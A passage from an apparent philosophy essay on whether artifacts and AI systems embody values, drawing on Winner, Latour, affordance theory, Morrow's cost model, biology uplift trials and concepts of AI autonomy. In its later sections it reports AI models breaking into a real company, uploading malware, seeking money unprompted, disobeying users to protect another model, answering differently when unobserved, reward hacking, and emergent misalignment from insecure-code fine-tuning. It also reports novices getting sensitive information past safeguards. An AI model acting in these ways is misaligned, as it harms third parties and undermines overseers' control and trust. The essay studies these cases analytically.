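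The story may not be true. Joerges challenged it in 1999, as did Woolgar and Cooper. Joerges disputed the evidence that Winner had taken from Caro, and Moses may have built low for other reasons, in which case the bridges were not a deliberate means of exclusion. Van de Poel and Kroes add that it is unclear whether the bridges made it impossible to reach the beaches by public transport. If buses could get there anyway, the bridges were at most a failed attempt at exclusion.

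The philosophical point does not depend on whether the story about Moses is true. Pitt's thesis is that artifacts cannot embody values, and Heyndels notes that it fails if somebody could build such a bridge. The dispute between Joerges and Winner even counts against Pitt's second premise. They disagree about what the evidence shows, and gathering evidence would have little point if nobody could ever identify a bridge's purpose. But the case no longer works as a historical example. Miller, who uses the bridges to show how long values can last in concrete, says that the paper assumes the story for the sake of argument.

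Winner also gives the example of Cyrus McCormick II, who was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders in the mid-1880s when he installed new moulding machines at a factory in Chicago for an estimated $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and McCormick abandoned them after three years. But unskilled workers could run them, and by then he had used them to destroy the union.

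The mechanical tomato harvester had similar effects without the motive. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s onwards, and it saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand. But each machine cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only for large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although total production rose. By the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot, and two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner attributes the result to decades of publicly funded research that favoured big agricultural businesses.

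Neither case fits comfortably with the idea that only the use of a technology can be good or bad, because neither involved a bad user. McCormick intended harm, but a worker who made castings on the new machines was using them normally. The harvester is closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk, since a farmer who picked tomatoes with it did nothing wrong and no single person could have prevented the outcome.

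Winner's clearest example of the second kind of political artifact is the atom bomb. It is so destructive that any government that owns one, democratic or dictatorial, has to keep it under a strict chain of command. Other technologies only favour a particular political arrangement. Advocates of solar power argued that it suits local, democratic control because people can install it in small units, but they did not claim that it requires democracy. Winner was sceptical even of this weaker claim, and expected the social effects to depend on how people built and organised the systems.

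It is difficult to prove that a technology requires a particular social arrangement. Plato thought that a ship at sea needs one captain and an obedient crew, and Friedrich Engels argued similarly about ships, railways and cotton mills. Winner accepts that such claims are only partly empirical, since they also depend on what people are willing to count as necessary. The requirements can also extend beyond the technology itself. If power stations ran on recycled plutonium, the fear of theft might lead a government to wiretap ordinary citizens, and each new measure would seem reasonable once the plutonium existed.

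### The gun and the person holding it

The sociologist Bruno Latour thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the person or the artifact is responsible. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, he compares the National Rifle Association's slogan with the opposite one, that guns kill people. Under the NRA's slogan, a gun only makes it easier for its owner to do what they already wanted, whereas the opposite slogan implies that it turns a decent citizen into a killer.

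Latour objects that both slogans treat the person and the gun as if neither changed when they came together. When someone who is angry but too weak to take revenge picks up a gun, the person and the gun become a combined agent, whose goal may be new. Someone who wanted only to injure an enemy may want to kill once the gun is in their hand. Latour thinks that most actions belong to combinations like this. He writes that it is the US Air Force that flies, not B-52 bombers. He concludes that neither people nor guns kill by themselves and that responsibility for the action must be shared among everything that took part.

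In a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's volume, Peter-Paul Verbeek defends a more cautious version. He argues that a speed bump is not itself a moral agent, but that technologies influence people's moral decisions by affecting what they notice and which choices they face. His best example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. A scan can measure the fold at the back of a fetus's neck, which may indicate a disorder. Although nobody developed ultrasound for this purpose, parents who would once have waited for the birth now have a decision to make where abortion is available, and even refusing the scan is a decision.

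Two other contributors to the volume, Illies and Meijers, object that if a man and his pistol act together, we ought to put the pistol in prison too. Verbeek replies that a thing can influence a decision without deserving any blame for it. His reply is sensible, but it makes the position less radical than Latour makes it sound. If only people deserve blame, saying that a gun shares responsibility seems to mean little more than that it helped cause the outcome.

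Verbeek has written that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman and the other person a potential victim. Miller also worries that if this argument rests on what it is like to hold a gun, it is unclear whose experience counts, and people who have never held one can't judge. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and it felt like "carrying a heavy broomstick". But Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger.

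Miller offers this as a friendly criticism, and it doesn't apply to all of Verbeek's examples. Parents who are offered a scan have to accept or refuse it, whatever they think of ultrasound. Even for guns, researchers could study whether carrying one changes what people do, instead of asking how it feels.

### How far the arguments carry over to AI

Most artifacts discussed in this debate are inert. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, argue that AI agents are a better counterexample, one that Pitt should find hard to reject. Pitt connects values with decisions, and a bridge makes no decisions, but an AI agent ranks the available options and picks one. If it ranks them by how honest or harmful they are, it has something Pitt said artifacts lack.

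Swoboda and Lauwaert require an internal model of morality that a system uses to compare its options. Good behaviour is not sufficient. A cash machine shows customers their correct balance, but only because people programmed it to display that number.

They describe two ways to provide one. The first, an "artificial conscience", is a language model trained on examples of people's everyday moral judgements. It scores every action open to an agent for immorality, and a high score makes the agent less likely to choose that action. The second is to instruct a language model to behave morally.

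Their evidence comes from experiments that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, in which agents played text adventure games. The researchers labelled the choices in 134 games for 13 kinds of bad behaviour, such as killing, stealing and manipulation. An agent trained with rewards behaved better in ten of the 13 categories when it had an artificial conscience, but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4 to be good, it improved in every category except deception, where it did slightly worse. It behaved best when they also told it not to care about winning achievements.

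These results support the general claim better than some of the details. Swoboda and Lauwaert say honesty is one of the values AI can embody, but both methods either failed to reduce deception or made it slightly worse. They suggest that the first agent's conscience had not learned to treat white lies as wrong, though they lacked the data to check.

If GPT-4 becomes kinder when told to be kind, it might become crueller when told to be cruel, and a defender of neutrality could say that this is how a neutral tool behaves. One could count the instruction as part of the artifact, as when a deployer writes permanent instructions into a product, but then the product embodies the value and the underlying model may not. The artificial conscience is better evidence than the instructed model that artifacts can carry values, because the developer builds it into the agent.

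The agents in those games are now several generations old. More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's replays of the Claude Opus 4.7 break-ins, in which clues that the attack was unauthorised made the model much less likely to go ahead. This suggests that, unlike a low bridge, which blocks buses whether or not they are authorised, the model gave authorisation some weight when choosing its actions, though not enough in the original runs.

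This kind of test is also easier to run on an AI system than on a bridge. Researchers can change one detail of a situation and run the model again, hundreds of times if necessary, whereas Joerges and Winner had to argue about what one man was thinking decades earlier. Pitt's second premise is therefore weaker for AI than for most artifacts, even though glancing at a model's billions of numbers reveals no more about its values than glancing at Pitt's blueprint does.

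Other parts of the debate apply less neatly to AI. The argument from function works best for a dike or a bench, which has one main purpose. A general-purpose language model writes poems and code and answers questions about tax, so as a whole it looks more like a knife. A narrower system may be different. The lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group resembles the HP camera. Heyndels could say that the model goes against fairness even if nobody designed it to, but van de Poel and Kroes's condition would not cover it.

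Miller's point about durability applies to some AI systems more than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can retrain or replace it much more easily than a city can rebuild a subway. But once people have downloaded copies of a model, the developer can't get them back, and whatever it built into them may remain in use for years.

The choice between those two ways of releasing a model is political in Winner's first sense, because it determines how much power the developer keeps over users. AI as a whole does not seem to require a chain of command, as the atom bomb does, since people can run many models on their own machines. Plutonium may be a closer comparison. If a model could help someone build a weapon, governments would have a reason to monitor its users, and that monitoring would include innocent people.

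### A trained refusal

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions on making nerve gas. This is perhaps the clearest case in AI of a value that somebody sets by design, so it is a good test of the arguments.

A tester could send the model the same requests before and after the training and count the refusals, even though Pitt could inspect the model's numbers and find no refusal there, let alone a concern for human life. The company's design documents might also explain what the refusal is for. On van de Poel and Kroes's account, the model embodies the value of safety if the refusal can help protect people and does so because the company designed it to.

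The answer is less certain under Miller's principle. The company may have trained the refusal mainly to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, arguably another reasonable justification for the same feature. As with the armrests on the bench, knowing that a design has a good effect does not tell us why somebody chose it.

Swoboda and Lauwaert would also want to know how the refusal works. A simple filter that blocks any message containing "nerve gas" is like the cash machine. It would block a historian's question but miss a chemist who used another name for the gas. A model that weighed the possible harm against the possible benefit would come closer to having a value in their sense. Both would refuse a blunt request for a recipe, so testers would need disguised and borderline requests to tell them apart.

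A refusal can embody a value and still fail when a user disguises the request, just as a dike can embody safety and still be overtopped by a flood. Someone who has downloaded the model might also train it to stop refusing. The altered copy would no longer embody the value, though the original still would. So the value belongs to a particular version of a model, and it would be wrong to conclude that language models in general embody safety.

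The refusal also shows why it is a mistake to look only at users. Suppose two people with the same murderous plan put the same question to different models, and only one of them gets the recipe. The difference comes from the developers' choices. The developer whose model gave the recipe could have prevented the harm without changing the user's intentions. The case is still misuse, and it does not follow that a model without the refusal embodies a bad value, any more than a kitchen knife does because it has no guard against stabbing.

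### Carrying a value without acting alone

Rejecting the neutrality thesis is compatible with believing that AI systems never act on their own. A sea dike embodies the value of safety, but it doesn't decide to hold back the sea. Heyndels insists that humans remain the proper targets of responsibility, and regards talk of values in artifacts partly as a reminder of what makers owe to others. Verbeek, too, denies that things are moral agents in themselves. If these philosophers are right, we should look for responsibility among designers as well as users, but still only among people.

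Swoboda and Lauwaert go further, since their argument depends on AI agents making decisions. But they assume that agents do this, and they do not claim that such systems have consciousness, beliefs or desires. They give evidence that a moral model changes which options an agent selects, but they did not set out to show how independent the agent is of the people who built it and gave it a goal.

A system can also choose harmful actions without embodying any moral value. In one of the text adventures, the player meets an armed enemy and can earn an achievement by eliminating him. Swoboda and Lauwaert expect an agent without a conscience to shoot, because shooting leads to a reward. The agent's trainers gave it the goal of winning and let it work out how. The model that refuses to explain nerve gas is the reverse case, since it embodies a moral value but only declines.

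Latour's gunman is closer to the problem of autonomy, because a person and a gun together can end up with a goal that the person did not have at first. Something similar happened in the Claude Opus 4.7 break-ins. But the gunman still has to aim the gun, whereas nobody pointed Claude at the real company. To decide whether that counts as acting on its own, we need to know how the model chose its target, and the debate over bridges and benches provides no evidence about that.

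## How a system can make harm more likely without intending it

If every household in a city acquired a gun, more quarrels would probably end in a death, even if nobody became any angrier. This doesn't require guns to have a will, and it would be true whether or not they embody moral values. Researchers describe such effects using the concept of an affordance, which is an action that an object makes possible or easier for a particular user in particular circumstances.

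### From Gibson to Davis

In *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, Laddapong (2021) interviewed the sociologist Jenny Davis about affordances, a concept that has passed through several disciplines. Davis said it began with the psychologist James J. Gibson, who had studied how pilots in the Second World War interacted with their aircraft. For Gibson, affordances are what an environment offers an animal, good or bad, so they depend on both the environment and the animal. A ledge at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a toddler.

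Don Norman brought the idea of affordances to design in *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988) and paid more attention to what people notice. A chair affords lifting only to someone strong enough to lift it, but that person also has to realise that it isn't bolted to the floor. Norman thought designers should make it obvious what people can do with an object.

Davis thinks that many later researchers were wrong to treat affordances as either present or absent. A staircase affords climbing, but a steep one is hard to climb, and some people cannot climb it at all. Davis and Chouinard (2016), in *Theorizing Affordances*, therefore grade how objects affect people. They say, metaphorically, that an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. A rope fence "requests" that people keep out, because they can easily step over it, and an electric fence "demands" it.

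The strength of the effect depends on what users know about the object, what they can do with it, and whether other people and institutions support that use. Most people can't start a locked car without the key, but the lock only discourages an experienced thief, who can start the engine by rearranging the wires.

A language model's trained refusal to explain nerve gas likewise stops an amateur but only discourages someone who can disguise the question. So whether the model affords learning about nerve gas depends on who is using it and how. Davis (2023), who has applied the framework to machine learning, describes affordances as how a technology's features shape its effects without determining them. The term has since appeared in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

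### Values without a designer's intention

Klenk uses affordances to explain how an artifact can embody a value that nobody meant to give it. In Klenk's account, as Tollon (2021) describes it in *Artifacts and affordances*, an artifact embodies a value if it enables valuable actions, and it embodies something bad if it enables harmful ones. An AK-47 embodies something bad, even if nobody ever fires it, because it makes killing easy, which we have reason to oppose.

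Van de Poel and Kroes had made embodied values depend on what the designer was trying to achieve. Suppose one engineer designs a winch for rescuing climbers, and another builds an identical winch for hauling away stolen safes. On their account, the two winches could embody different values. On Klenk's account, they embody the same values because they make the same actions easier. Investigators can therefore identify a winch's values by watching what people manage to do with it, without having to discover what its engineer was thinking. This partly answers Pitt's complaint that nobody can find values by examining an artifact.

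On this account, almost everything could turn out to have values, since almost anything can serve as a weapon. Klenk mentions a comic film in which a murderer takes years to kill someone with a spoon. It would be silly to call spoons bad just because they make killing possible. Klenk addresses this by asking how many people would gain the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. By these standards, the rifle is far worse than the spoon.

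The test's weak point is the word "normal", which Klenk accepts probably can't be defined without value judgments. This creates a practical problem for AI systems. If a normal user is a typical one, the test ignores the few people who try to get around a chatbot's refusals, who may account for most of the harm and are the users a safety team worries about.

Tollon agrees with Klenk that affordances are objective. A glass of water affords drinking even when nobody is thirsty. But thirst affects whether anyone drinks it, so Tollon adds that affordances differ in how much they mean to a person and in their force. A forest path is just a way out for one walker and the way home for another. As for force, Tollon thinks an AK-47 invites lethal use more strongly than a small handgun does.

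The comparison between the AK-47 and the handgun is plausible, but Tollon supports it by pointing out that designers made the AK-47 to be as lethal as possible, whereas the handgun was arguably for self-defence. This argument relies on designers' intentions, which the affordance account was supposed to do without, so rate of fire would be a better reason.

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) applies the idea to systems that produce text, images and speech. Such systems make it natural for people to treat their output as if someone with intentions had produced it, and people often do so without believing that the system is conscious. Klenk argues that this can matter morally even if the system has no intentions. The same humanlike manner that comforts a lonely user could presumably make a fraudster's chatbot more convincing, even if the developer did not want that.

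### Morrow on costs

Affordances explain why an action becomes easier, but not how many more people will do it. The philosopher David Morrow addresses that question by treating difficulty as a cost. He uses the result to argue against a version of the neutrality thesis that is harder to refute than Pitt's.

In this version, an invention can do more harm than good only if vicious preferences affect how people use it, or if people with decent preferences use it in ignorance. A preference is vicious if we could condemn someone just for having it, as with the wish to hurt an innocent person. All other preferences, including ordinary impatience, count as "minimally decent". The drug thalidomide is an example of harm through ignorance, because the people who used it against nausea meant well but did not know what it would do. The thesis makes a parallel claim about good effects, which require decent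 preferences or a vicious person's ignorance.

Defenders of this thesis can accept that gas chambers are a terrible invention with no innocent use and still trace the whole evil to the people who wanted them. In a commentary on Morrow published by IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, the writer finds the ignorance clause too generous and would prefer to count only blameworthy ignorance.

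Morrow's own argument begins with the observation that inventions make some goals easier to reach, because they require less money, time, effort or embarrassment. For example, a woman who likes musicals lives three hours from New York. Seeing a Broadway show takes her nine hours, including travel, so she goes to the local theatre instead. If a fast train cuts each journey to one hour, the outing takes five hours, and she may start going to Broadway even though her tastes haven't changed.

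Sometimes such a change leaves everyone worse off. Morrow's main example is industrial fishing. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten boats share a bay and each crew can make one extra trip a week. The extra catch is worth 10 to the crew, but it depletes the stock, a loss of 2 to every crew, including the one that made the trip. With old nets the trip takes labour worth 12, so a crew would lose 4 by going, and stays at home. New nets cut the labour to 1. Each crew now gains 7 by going, whatever the others do. If all ten go, each earns 10 but loses 1 in labour and 20 through the shrinking stock, so every crew ends up 11 worse off than if nobody had gone.

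None of the crews wants to empty the bay, and they could all know exactly what is happening, so the harm is hard to blame on vice or ignorance. It is closest to structural risk. It doesn't fit misuse, because nobody intends the damage, or autonomy risk, because the nets make no choices.

Morrow's other examples involve self-control. Television, and now streaming, has made an evening of mild entertainment almost effortless, while learning an instrument is still hard work. People tend to give too much weight to immediate rewards, so these inventions have led some of them to give up activities that would have made them happier in the long run, again without making them wicked.

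A defender of neutrality might answer that the crews' selfishness and the viewers' laziness are vices. Morrow replies that morality cannot demand constant sacrifice, particularly when one crew's restraint would barely help the fish. And if nearly everyone has these vices, a thesis that holds only for people without them is of little use to anyone deciding whether to release an invention.

The IEET commentary is less forgiving, arguing that a fisherman who understands how overfishing works and does it anyway deserves some blame, as does a person who knowingly wastes an afternoon on Netflix. This seems right, but a little blame for each crew may not account for the size of the loss. The commentary also points out that lower costs can do good. Cheap monitoring, for example, makes it easier to enforce a fishing quota.

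### A thousand people and a cheaper crime

Morrow's fishing crews are decent people, but the same model works for acts that are plainly harmful. Imagine 1,000 people who could each commit a certain fraud. What they would gain from it varies evenly from 0 to 100, and each of them commits it if the gain exceeds the cost. The cost includes the work, the skill required and the risk of arrest. If the cost is *c*, the number who act is

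1,000 × (100 − *c*) / 100.

Fifty people commit the fraud when it costs 95. A new tool lowers the cost to 80, and 200 people commit it. The cost fell by only about a sixth and nobody became greedier, but there are four times as many frauds.

The proportional increase depends on the starting cost. If the cost had fallen from 50 to 35, also a drop of 15, the number of frauds would have risen from 500 to 650, an increase of 30 percent. Easy crimes are already common, so making them slightly easier adds proportionally few. A similar tool can multiply the number of crimes that were rare because they were difficult.

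We can assess how much of the harm is due to the tool and how much to the people by removing each in turn and counting the frauds that remain.

| | Frauds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tool and the motives are present | 200 | – |
| Without the tool, the cost returns to 95 | 50 | 75% |
| Without the motives, nobody would gain more than 80 | 0 | 100% |

The two reductions add up to 175%. For the extra 150 frauds alone, they add up to 200%, because removing either the tool or the motives prevents all of them. The totals exceed 100% because each of those frauds needed both a person who would gain more than 80 and a tool that brought the cost down to 80, so adding the reductions counts the same frauds twice. Splitting them half and half would be a convention, like deciding what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

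A person and the tool can therefore both be causes of the same fraud, and proving that a person committed it does not rule out the tool as a cause. An investigator cannot tell from one of the 200 frauds alone whether it was among the extra 150, because the fraudster's motive and method may be the same either way.

The example assumes that some people stand to gain between 80 and 95. If nobody did, the tool would add no new fraudsters. The formula also counts each person once, although a real fraudster with a cheaper method might commit fraud ten times. To apply the model to AI, we need to know how far a system lowers the cost and how many people stand to gain slightly less than the old cost.

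### Measurements of uplift

Researchers call the improvement in what people can do with an AI system its "uplift". Many trials that measure uplift concern biology, because of the fear that AI could help an amateur make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial run in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and received no instructions.

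Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial boost).

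AI also seemed to make the work easier for people who never finished it. More participants in the AI group completed 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In Morrow's terms, the cost seems to have fallen but remained too high for most participants.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the mid-2025 models had made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and had responded badly to poorly written questions. A lack of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and a new trial might find more uplift. This is an inference from the quality of the advice, though, and better advice may not help a novice who can't carry it out.

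Models of the same generation made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so many participants were not using them as effectively as they could have. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

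The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The two trials gave beginners similar models, and Davis's framework suggests that the difference arises because answering a question on a screen takes much less dexterity than keeping cells alive.

Neither trial directly measured how much work a harmful task takes. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer, though its task was harmless. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave participants eight hours of working time to make a piece of AI training software run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. If the same were true of a harmful software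 task, the newer model would reduce the labour required by almost half. But this was a pilot study of one task, and skill at speeding up code may not carry over to other work.

METR compared two AI models, whereas Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether a new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. Beam's users scored lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even firm evidence that Beam helped no more than Kimi K3 would not have shown that Beam was harmless. In the fraud example, a second tool that also lowers the cost to 80 adds no frauds as long as the first is available. If every developer uses the previous model as its baseline, each release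 can look harmless while the cost stays low.

Cyberattacks provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attacks with AI that were faster and cheaper but not novel. AI may still have made a substantial difference, since in the cost model the extra 150 frauds were of exactly the same kind as the first 50.

The Centre's account covers real attackers, which no trial can do, but it has no comparison group. We can't tell from it how many of the attacks would have happened without AI, or whether a rise comes from new attackers or from old ones working faster. The trials' participants were volunteers who attempted the tasks because researchers had asked them to, so the results indicate how much easier AI makes the tasks for someone who has already decided to try, but not how many people would want to try.

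### What users already wanted

Someone who thinks tools are neutral can accept all these measurements. The 150 extra fraudsters would have liked the money before the tool existed, and on this view the lower cost only revealed that desire, as a gun does in Latour's reading of the National Rifle Association's slogan.

The reply is correct about the fraud example, because the example holds everyone's preferences fixed. It is also a reasonable view of blame, since someone who commits fraud when it costs 80 can hardly excuse it by saying that it used to cost 95. But it gives us no reason to leave the tool alone. Before the tool arrived, 150 potential victims were safe because defrauding them was too much trouble. The tool put them at risk, even though the thieves were just as greedy before.

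It works less well for Morrow's fishing crews. The new nets may have shown that each crew wanted more fish, but they didn't show that anyone wanted an empty bay. We can't predict the result just from what each person wants, because it also depends on how easily everyone else can act.

The reply also assumes that people have one settled wish, which a lower cost reveals. Suppose someone would gain 90 from a fraud but would feel guilt equal to a loss of 8. If the fraud costs 85 to commit, the net gain of 5 is less than the guilt, and the person stays honest. If it costs 80, the net gain of 10 exceeds the guilt, and the person commits the fraud. The person wanted both the money and a clear conscience in each case, and the cost of the fraud determined which they chose.

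Tollon's evidence on pensions raises a similar doubt. When the UK began enrolling workers in retirement plans unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37%. If choices reveal preferences, the workers whose choice changed did not want a pension under the old rules but did want one under the new rules. A neutralist could rightly say that filling in a form takes effort, but if an hour of paperwork is enough to reverse the choice, the earlier preference was not very firm.

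Tollon goes further and argues that technology can change what people value. The microwave oven made it easy to heat a frozen meal for one, and eating alone became more attractive. A change in values is harder to establish than the effect on pensions, because people may always have liked eating alone but found it inconvenient. The case against the neutralist doesn't depend on such a change, since a tool can cause more harm even if people's desires stay the same.

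The cost model applies only when somebody wants to do the act. It therefore cannot explain the break-ins by Claude Opus 4.7, because nobody at Anthropic wanted an attack on a real company.

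## When an AI system counts as acting on its own

Whether Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company on its own depends on what "on its own" means. People use the word "autonomy" for at least four things:

- Working without supervision: nobody watches or approves each step.
- Choosing the means: a person sets a goal, and the system decides how to reach it.
- Having goals that nobody gave it: the system pursues an end that neither its developers nor its users chose.
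- Moral autonomy: the system governs itself by principles that it understands and accepts, and so can deserve praise or blame.

A machine can have one of these without the others. A washing machine works without supervision but chooses nothing, while a chess program chooses its moves even when people are watching. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Willison (2026) gives an everyday example of an agent choosing the means. Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to work out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar, then went to do something around the house. A few minutes later, the agent was opening browser windows on Willison's computer to look at the page, although Willison had not told it to use a browser.

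Autonomy risk requires only one of the four things on the list, the choice of means. Working without supervision is not enough, because a washing machine that floods the kitchen while its owner is out has broken down without choosing anything. It is also not necessary, since an agent can delete the wrong files in front of a user who is too slow to stop it. Moral autonomy matters for blame, but a system could be dangerous without it, as a tiger is. Showing that AI has no conscience is therefore not enough to show that it is only a tool.

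The risk would be greater if an agent had goals that nobody gave it. Such an agent might continue after its user cancels the task, which an agent that pursues only a delegated goal has no reason to do. It might also be more likely to achieve its goals if it hid what it was doing.

People can easily mistake a step towards a goal for a new goal. In one of the 2026 break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a service it needed to complete a test exercise. Nobody had told it to get money, but doing so served the goal the testers had set. A system would have a goal of its own if it pursued that goal even when doing so did not help with the task. Anthropic found no evidence of such goals in the four incidents it assessed that September.

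Case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026 come closer. In some of them, a model disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model or steer a human colleague. Anthropic describes this as a model pursuing "its own motivation". Even so, it can be hard to tell whose goal a model is pursuing. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a test scenario in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive had told it to stop. But the researchers had instructed Claude to "do the right thing", so its defiance arguably served a goal that a person had given it. The Bureau also questioned how much such constructed scenarios can prove.

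### Whether AI systems have goals at all

Choosing a means seems to require having an end, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems literally have ends. Machines qualify relatively easily under Daniel Dennett's account in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is far quicker to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will pick a good move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, and argued that a system has beliefs and desires if the stance reliably predicts a wide enough variety of its behaviour.

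One objection is that a thermostat would then want the room to be warm. Dennett accepted that the thermostat belongs at the bottom of the same scale. But we gain almost nothing by talking about its desires, because we can predict its behavior just as easily from how it works.

The sign of a goal is that the route changes when something blocks it, while the destination stays the same. The psychologist William James described this behaviour in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). In his example, Romeo looks for a way round a wall built between him and Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in between.

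Some recent philosophers think that current AI systems pass tests of roughly this kind. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung treats agency as a matter of degree and assesses it along several dimensions, including how goal-directed a system is, how far ahead it plans and whether it acts for reasons. Dung had already argued in *Current Cases of AI Misalignment and Their Implications for Future Risks* (2023) that some language models and game-playing agents are misaligned, which implies that they have goals. In a well-known case of such misalignment, an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game in 2016 drove in circles hitting the same targets because that earned more points than finishing the race. Goldstein and Levinstein were more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They thought that language models meet the main philosophical conditions for representing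 the world, but found the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive.

Sceptics answer that all this projects human traits onto programs that predict text. Murray Shanahan, in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), points out that a bare language model estimates which words are likely to come next. If it completes a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong", we learn something about the text it was trained on, but should hesitate to say that it believes anything. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers read too much into striking anecdotes, and Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers risk the same error when they describe behaviour in mental terms without proper control conditions.

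Even if the sceptics are right, autonomy risk may be no smaller. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two colleagues suggest that a chatbot that appears to want to survive is playing a character who wants to. They add that an agent playing this character could still do real damage if it had access to email or a bank account. Researchers at Anthropic have likewise discussed the idea that Claude is something like a character in an AI-generated story.

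The dispute matters more for predicting what a system will do next. A stable goal would lead to similar behaviour in many settings, whereas a character the system is playing might disappear when the story changes. Other researchers, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, asked whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Either kind of failure could cause harm, but only a system with a stable goal would keep working towards the same harmful end after people blocked its first attempt.

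Asking an AI system whether it acted on its own does not settle the question. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) discusses users who accused Claude of silently sabotaging their machine-learning projects, and argues that a model's apology is not evidence of sabotage. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its first report on its own incidents should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. When researchers asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they said that no outside observer would see the reply.

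### What "knowingly" would require

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" so broadly that it covers whatever a system could in principle have predicted. By that standard, a doctor who had read about a patient's allergy but never connected it with the prescription would have knowingly poisoned the patient, though most people would call the doctor careless.

A stricter reading would require the information to affect what the system does. Researchers can test for this by changing the evidence and seeing whether the behaviour changes, without deciding whether the system is conscious. Mythos 5 is a difficult case. During its break-in it wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and it uploaded malicious software to a public repository, where 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of the evidence it had seen, those copies were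 much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. So the model was able to recognise that the systems were real, and it probably knew this in Shah and colleagues' sense.

On the stricter reading, the answer is less clear. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It may have failed to conclude that the internet was real, or it may have given that conclusion too little weight. The model's internal activity provided only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state.

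Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. It resembles a removal man who empties the wrong house because he believes the owner has agreed. He knows that he is emptying a house but not that he lacks permission. Shah and colleagues' definition would have to specify whether a system must know that it is causing damage or that it lacks permission.

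An agent that acts on a false assumption has still made a choice, so autonomy risk does not depend on whether the agent knew the facts. In the same way, the removal man chose to carry out the furniture even though he had the wrong address. What an agent knew does affect how much we should worry about its next choice. Better information would have stopped the removal man, but it did much less to stop Mythos 5.

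### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found that training can give a model harmful tendencies that appear nowhere in the training examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, which the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention.

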